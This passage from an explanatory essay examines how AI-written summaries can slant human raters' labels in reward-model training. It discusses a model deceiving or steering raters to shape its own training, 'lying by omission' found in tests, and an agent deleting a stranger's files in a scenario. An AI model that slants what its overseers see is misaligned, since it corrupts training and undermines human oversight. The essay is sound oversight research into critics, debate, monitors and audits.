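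Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that models in real products have learned to mislead people after developers trained them on user feedback. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when researchers rewarded persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made two open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average, and raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Commercial models gained about 0.6 points. Across the experiments, methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

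### A deliberate strategy

A model that deliberately slanted queries to influence its own training would be engaging in strategic deception. Developers' own assessments show little sign of this so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had judged a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk", meaning little risk that it would act on aims its developers didn't intend.

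*Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, mentions instances of "lying by omission" during tests. These show that the behaviour occurred, but not that it was part of a plan to influence training.

Some of the evidence in such assessments also comes from AI. Anthropic has published a system card that contains an automated audit of the model's behaviour, including how often it misleads users, and Claude's own review of the assessment. Nothing suggests that either was slanted, but a model acting strategically would have a reason to influence this kind of document.

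### From persuasive conversations to short summaries

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how far each human group shifted opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI shifted it.

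| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a further experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

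The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

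A short summary has no room for 37 claims, so an AI writing one loses its main advantage. The summary could still be as persuasive as the work of a very good human advocate, and no developer would want a champion debater with a stake in the answer to write her scenarios. The 2025 experiments compare short text with conversation more directly, because some participants read only a single 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. The message alone therefore produced a shift of roughly 7 points, about two-thirds of the conversation's effect or slightly more.

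The AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again several months later. That decline matters for an election, but a rater records her label within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade.

However, the models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and participants had no rubric. The results are evidence of how much a slanted text could move raters, but they don't show that summarisers usually write such texts.

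### A summariser that puts benefits first

Suppose a summariser always mentions an action's benefits before its risks, and raters, having formed a good impression, give the risks only 80% of the weight they otherwise would. If one option carries more risk than the other, this helps the riskier option more, so the effect doesn't cancel out when raters compare the two.

In the unsecured folder example, if deleting the records has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 4.5, its total value is −0.5. If reporting them has a benefit of 1 and a risk of 1, its total value is 0. With neutral summaries, about 38% of raters would choose deletion. With benefits first, deletion seems worth 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 and reporting 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so deletion becomes the majority choice, at about 55%.

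A reward model fitted to many such labels learns to count a unit of risk as 0.8 of a unit of benefit. Suppose it then scores a new case in which an agent could shut down a stranger's entire server to stop a leak, with a benefit of 9 and a risk of 10. The raters' real values put this at 9 − 10 = −1, but the reward model gives it 9 − 8 = +1. The error grows with the risk, so a developer who tests the reward model on everyday, low-risk cases would find little wrong with it.

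If the developer also uses this reward model to train the next summariser, the slant can grow, because a summariser trained to give risks less weight may also give them less space. Suppose each round's discount is the original 20% plus half of the previous round's discount. The discount then rises from 20% to 30%, then 35%, and levels off at 40%, where 71% of raters would choose deletion. If nothing carries over between rounds, the discount stays at 20%.

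These figures and the direction of the effect are invented. Some readers may give more weight to the risks because they come last, and the reward model would then learn to be too cautious.

### Objections

People slant queries too. Human researchers wrote nearly all the problems in the framing literature, and a developer's employees may want their agent to look good. Replacing AI writers with human ones therefore wouldn't produce neutral queries, and it could make them worse. Using many human writers can still reduce the overall slant, because independent slants partly cancel out. If 50 people write the queries and their slants vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average slant will typically be about 0.07. If one model writes every query, its slant isn't reduced by averaging. Using many people helps less when they share guidelines, an employer or a culture,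 since the slants these cause don't average out.

A stronger objection is that raters may do worse without help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence. Showing people the model's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 on those it got wrong, although the smaller gain could be due to chance. Accuracy across all the questions rose by about 10 points, with no sign that the model's errors did harm, so refusing AI help on such questions would be a mistake.

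The benefit isn't universal. In a fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that nearly all the gain came from letting the AI decide selected cases by itself, and showing people its predictions on the others added almost nothing. Both studies used questions with right answers, and the AI didn't decide how to describe the case in either one.

AI help can make raters more accurate and still make their labels worse for training. Suppose unaided raters judge 70 of 100 cases correctly, with 15 errors that are too lenient and 15 that are too strict. With AI summaries, they judge 80 correctly, but all 20 errors are too lenient. Training on the second set of labels would make the reward model too lenient. A developer deciding whether to use the summaries therefore needs to know the direction of the remaining errors as well as their number.

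The last objection is that nobody has caught a deployed model steering its raters on purpose. This is a good reason to think that deliberate steering is rare or absent today, but it isn't conclusive, because someone would have to compare many summaries with their sources to find it. The argument also doesn't depend on intent. It applies equally to a summariser that steers raters through an unintended habit, and developers can measure such habits now.

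## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Developers can weaken presentation effects by changing the question, the writer or what the rater can check, and they can measure the remaining effect by randomising descriptions. In the more successful trials, an opposing argument, a link to the source or a warning about a doubtful claim raised people's accuracy by 5 to 32 percentage points. But those trials used questions with right answers, so they are weaker evidence for questions about what an agent ought to do.

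### Changing the question

Asking for counts is the remedy that takes the least effort. It greatly reduced errors in the health-survey problem, but did less for people who saw only one version of the Linda problem. A developer can get around this by also asking about the broader event. For example, a query could ask how many of 100 folders like this one an outsider will open, and then in how many *of those* cases someone will sell the records. The form can reject a second number that is larger than the first, which rules out the conjunction fallacy. The rater has to give one more answer.

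Showing both frames takes only a few more words, as in "one in ten folders receives a visitor and nine in ten don't". This should reduce framing effects but not remove them, since DeKay still found an effect when both options were fully described. Some raters may find they have no preference, like the people who saw both versions of the disease problem, so the query should let them say that.

Side-by-side comparison helps raters judge features that are hard to interpret on their own, such as a number of safety checks, but it also exaggerates small differences. A developer who has the resources to ask twice could collect both separate ratings and direct comparisons. If the two methods favour different agents, the label depends on the format.

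A query can also list what the scenario leaves open, so that readers can see what is missing. For the folder, the list might include whether other copies of the records exist and whether the client would approve of deleting them. However, marking the gaps in the IBM biographies didn't make readers noticeably more likely to check the source. Naming a possibility can also make it seem more likely, as unpacking does. And a writer who slants the scenario can slant the list too.

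Developers can also test a draft on simulated respondents before any rater sees it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that did this for behavioural experiments. Four of the paper's authors judged its critiques of the study questions to be better than those written by people, so the result needs an independent check.

### Changing who writes the query

Prompt and decoding fixes hardly reduced changes of tone in AI-written review summaries, so it may be better to use a different model than to instruct the same one. If a developer uses a separate model and never trains it on the labels, its slant can't grow from one round to the next, but its initial slant remains. The separate model must also read the whole log, so each summary takes more compute than the agent's own report.

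A separate model may not be better at finding ordinary mistakes. In *ACT as Human* (2025), models chose which of GPT-4o's answers to a set of image questions a person should check. GPT-4o's criticism of its own answers led to 160 errors, and criticism by five other models led to between 149 and 170. But GPT-4o gained nothing by hiding errors in this test. The case for using a separate model is stronger when a summary affects the training of the model that wrote it.

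Several summarisers, like several human writers, help less when they share a slant. If each has a slant that varies around zero with standard deviation *σ*, and any two slants have a correlation of *ρ*, the average slant of *k* summarisers has a standard deviation of

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*).

Averaging over four independent summarisers reduces the standard deviation from *σ* = 0.5 to 0.25. If the correlation between summarisers, *ρ*, is 0.5, four reduce it only to 0.40, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.35. Models that learned from similar text and similar raters may well be correlated.

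*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when models acted as judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%. Increasing the panel from three to seven models made no significant difference.

A developer can give each rater one summary from a randomly chosen model without adding reading time. Showing every rater all four summaries takes longer but makes raters less likely to miss a fact that one summary omits. If each summariser had an independent 50% chance of mentioning the missing permission, all four would omit it about 6% of the time.

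### Adding a critic

A critic is a model that points out faults in a text before the rater judges it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of passages a few pages long. Some of the summaries' writers had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. People who saw eight AI-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without critiques. Reading the critiques added little time. The summaries' writers judged about the same share of the reported flaws valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so people weren't simply accepting more bad criticism.

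Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to criticise code. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked "flawless" answers down that far in only 6% of cases.

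This comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did, and people working with it fell in between. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from labels while adding consistent new ones.

Giving raters the same AI critique can also make them agree too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who used one AI critique rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A sample of four is too small to establish the cause, but if the critique drew the ratings together, a developer could mistake the agreement for evidence of reliable judgment.

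### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each should bring up facts that the other leaves out. A simpler version shows the rater one argument for each answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this on 192 people, who questioned a model that they knew was usually right. The model was right 75% of the time. People who had also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference wasn't strong enough evidence of an overall benefit. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall. In a second study, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

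Carro and colleagues tested full debates on little-known scientific topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not that answer was right.

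| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. However, the debate group started below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the adviser group. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the adviser group about 80. With groups that small, chance could easily produce the difference between their final scores. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate was better than a single adviser for judging claims about COVID-19.

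The faster interface for checking agents had made people more confident when they missed an error, but after a debate, confident people were right more often. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone. But a developer who kept only those answers would discard 72% of her labels.

Each debate adds as many as 600 words of reading, and voting needs several raters per label. Replacing the raters with models would be cheaper but less dependable. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites evidence that debate, like other forms of oversight, succeeds less often as the supervised system becomes stronger.

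For the unsecured folder, a debate would probably bring out both the missing permission and the risk to the woman. But neither "delete" nor "report" is the true answer, so we can't tell from these trials whether the labels would be better.

### Linking claims to their sources

Links to the source make it quicker to check a claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that review debt cases averaging 55 pages. It extracts quotes from the case file, checks that each one appears there, and only then writes a recommendation from those quotes, with links to the pages.

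Among 66 law students, those given this assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than the others and spent 26% less time on each legal requirement. They caught most, but not all, of the assistant's mistakes. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because the other students received no recommendations. But Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting a legal complaint cut reading time by 30%, while summaries alone saved no time.

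Links help less with omissions, because a fact that the text leaves out has no link. Of 19 cases with a defective address for the debtor, students with the assistant caught 12, and those without it caught 13. The assistant did help them find amounts that didn't match (17 of 18, compared with 11 without it).

Colour can direct attention to doubtful claims. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had people use an AI search tool to compare cars. When the tool gave wrong measurements, 26% of people chose the right car. This rose to 53% when the tool showed low-confidence numbers in red, and to 58% when it also showed high-confidence numbers in green. People who saw the colours were more likely to search again, which took extra time.

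The researchers arranged for the wrong numbers to have low confidence. If a model assigned high confidence to a wrong number, the error would go unmarked or even be coloured green. Colouring also can't show that a sentence is missing.

### Organising the evidence from a long run

Long runs need more than links, because the rater has to find the important decisions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose an *evidence-grounded behaviour graph*. For a recorded run, it works as follows:

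1. Software splits the record into pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a tool call with its result. Each piece keeps its location in the record.
2. The software groups the pieces into behaviours. Each consists of a demand, the agent's action and its response.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task and links related groups.
4. A language model, the *monitor*, reads the organised record and reports decisions that the user should check, with the evidence for each.

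Fixed rules carry out the first three steps, so a language model can't slant them. In the folder case, the record might show a demand to check links, an action that deleted a stranger's files, and a response that mentioned only broken links. Listing these together makes the mismatch easier to see.

The researchers tested the method on AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three parts. In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a program's description, and the monitor had to say which of the program's behaviours the description no longer covered. In SilentSwap, they changed what a program did without making any existing test fail. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected, and the monitor had to identify the decision that caused the objection. The table shows selected scores on a scale from 0 to 1, first with the original material and then with the graph.

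| Monitor | Missing requirements found | Silent changes located | Sessions with correct evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

The graph helped most with locating silent changes. The last column covers 100 sessions, so its gains are 3 to 12 sessions. For three of the monitors, the average score on that measure fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. The graph raised the score for the longest third to 0.53, so the monitors still cited no correct evidence in nearly half of those sessions. FeedbackTrace also contains only decisions that a user noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to find.

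These tests evaluate models as monitors, but they don't show whether people would make better decisions with the monitor's reports. A rater who reads only the reports is again relying on an AI's selection of information. The first column also suggests that a model asked to list what a scenario leaves open would miss much of it.

### What an AI should tell the rater

An AI that helps a rater could give its answer, report its confidence, or provide neither. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which is best for fact-checking. They measured *V*(*x*), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after the AI reports a probability *x* that the statement is true.

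The curve of *V* bent upwards, so exact figures were better than vague ones. In an invented example, people are right 65% of the time when the AI gives a figure of 50%, 72% when it gives 70%, and 83% when it gives 90%. If half of the cases are at 50% and half at 90%, people are right 74% of the time on average when given the exact figures, but only 72% of the time when given 70% for every case.

In the experiment, people relied too little on confident predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but exact figures still helped overall. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, helped about as much as exact figures.

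The most accurate policy gave exact figures and let the AI decide the cases it was confident about. This is a serious problem for oversight, because nobody sees the cases in which the AI is confident but wrong. The policy also assumes that the AI reports its probabilities honestly and that they are accurate. In a preference query, the developer wants the rater's own view. If the AI predicts that view and shows her the prediction, she may simply repeat it, so the AI should probably disclose facts and its uncertainty about them, but not a preferred answer.

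### Randomising the description

Randomising lets a developer measure *b*, the amount by which wording favours an option. She writes two descriptions of the same case, gives each rater one at random, and compares the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, she needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

raters per version, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares choosing the option under each description.

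| Shift in the share | Difference in *b* | Raters per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 71% | 0.9 | 80 |
| 50% to 62% | 0.5 | 250 |
| 50% to 56% | 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 95% to 96.9% | 0.5 | 1,700 |

Suppose 125 of 250 raters choose deletion after one version and 156 of 250 after the other. The estimated difference in *b* is ln(156/94) − ln(125/125), or 0.51. Its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.86, so even 500 raters give only a rough estimate for one query.

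Spreading the raters over many queries is more useful. If 50 queries each have two versions and five raters per version, the developer again has 250 labels for each set of versions. She can't learn much about any single query from these, but she can estimate the average slant, which is what a reward model learns. She can collect the labels during ordinary labelling, so the main extra work is writing the second versions. This works only if the versions differ in the same way each time, for example if one summariser wrote all the first versions and another wrote all the second.

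The comparison doesn't show which version is neutral. If two summarisers both favour deletion by 0.5, the labels for their versions will match and the estimate will be zero. The versions must also contain the same facts, or the estimate will include raters' reasonable responses to different evidence.

### Auditing against the full record

In a random audit, some raters read the full record instead of the summary, and the developer compares their labels with the original ones. If 5% of summaries are seriously misleading, a random sample of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample would take 59 hours at an hour per run. Runs of 3,000 steps might take 50 hours each, which would bring the total to nearly 3,000 hours.

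Auditing only suspicious runs finds more errors for the same effort. In *ACT as Human*, checks chosen by models found 149 to 170 errors, compared with 85 for random checks. But auditing only suspicious runs can't show how common errors are. The annotators in *Counsel* (2026) read only runs in which a judging model had flagged an error. This saved work, but they couldn't see errors that every judge had missed. So a developer also needs some random audits.

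Auditors may also under-report problems to save work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI-written labels had a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which reduced their workload. Requiring as much explanation for "no problem" as for "problem" would remove part of that incentive, but would slow every audit.

Even the full record may be difficult to judge. People with the full record of a computer-use agent's work caught 13 of 24 wrong results, or 54%. If 5% of summaries were misleading and auditors caught them at that rate, they would put the share at 2.7%, and the developer would need to audit about 110 runs for a 95% chance of catching even one. More audits won't help with a mistake subtle enough to deceive both the summariser and every auditor, because their answers will agree and the developer will count the summary as accurate.

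Planting known faults partly solves this. A developer could remove the sentence about permission from some summaries, leave the matching records complete, and count how often auditors notice. If they notice 54% of the planted omissions and report a problem in 2.7% of ordinary runs, the true rate is about 2.7/0.54, or 5%. The correction assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones, but in CriticGPT's tests, people found the bugs that contractors had inserted harder to catch than the natural ones. A rater had already found those natural bugs, so nobody knows how the inserted bugs compare with the ones that every rater missed.
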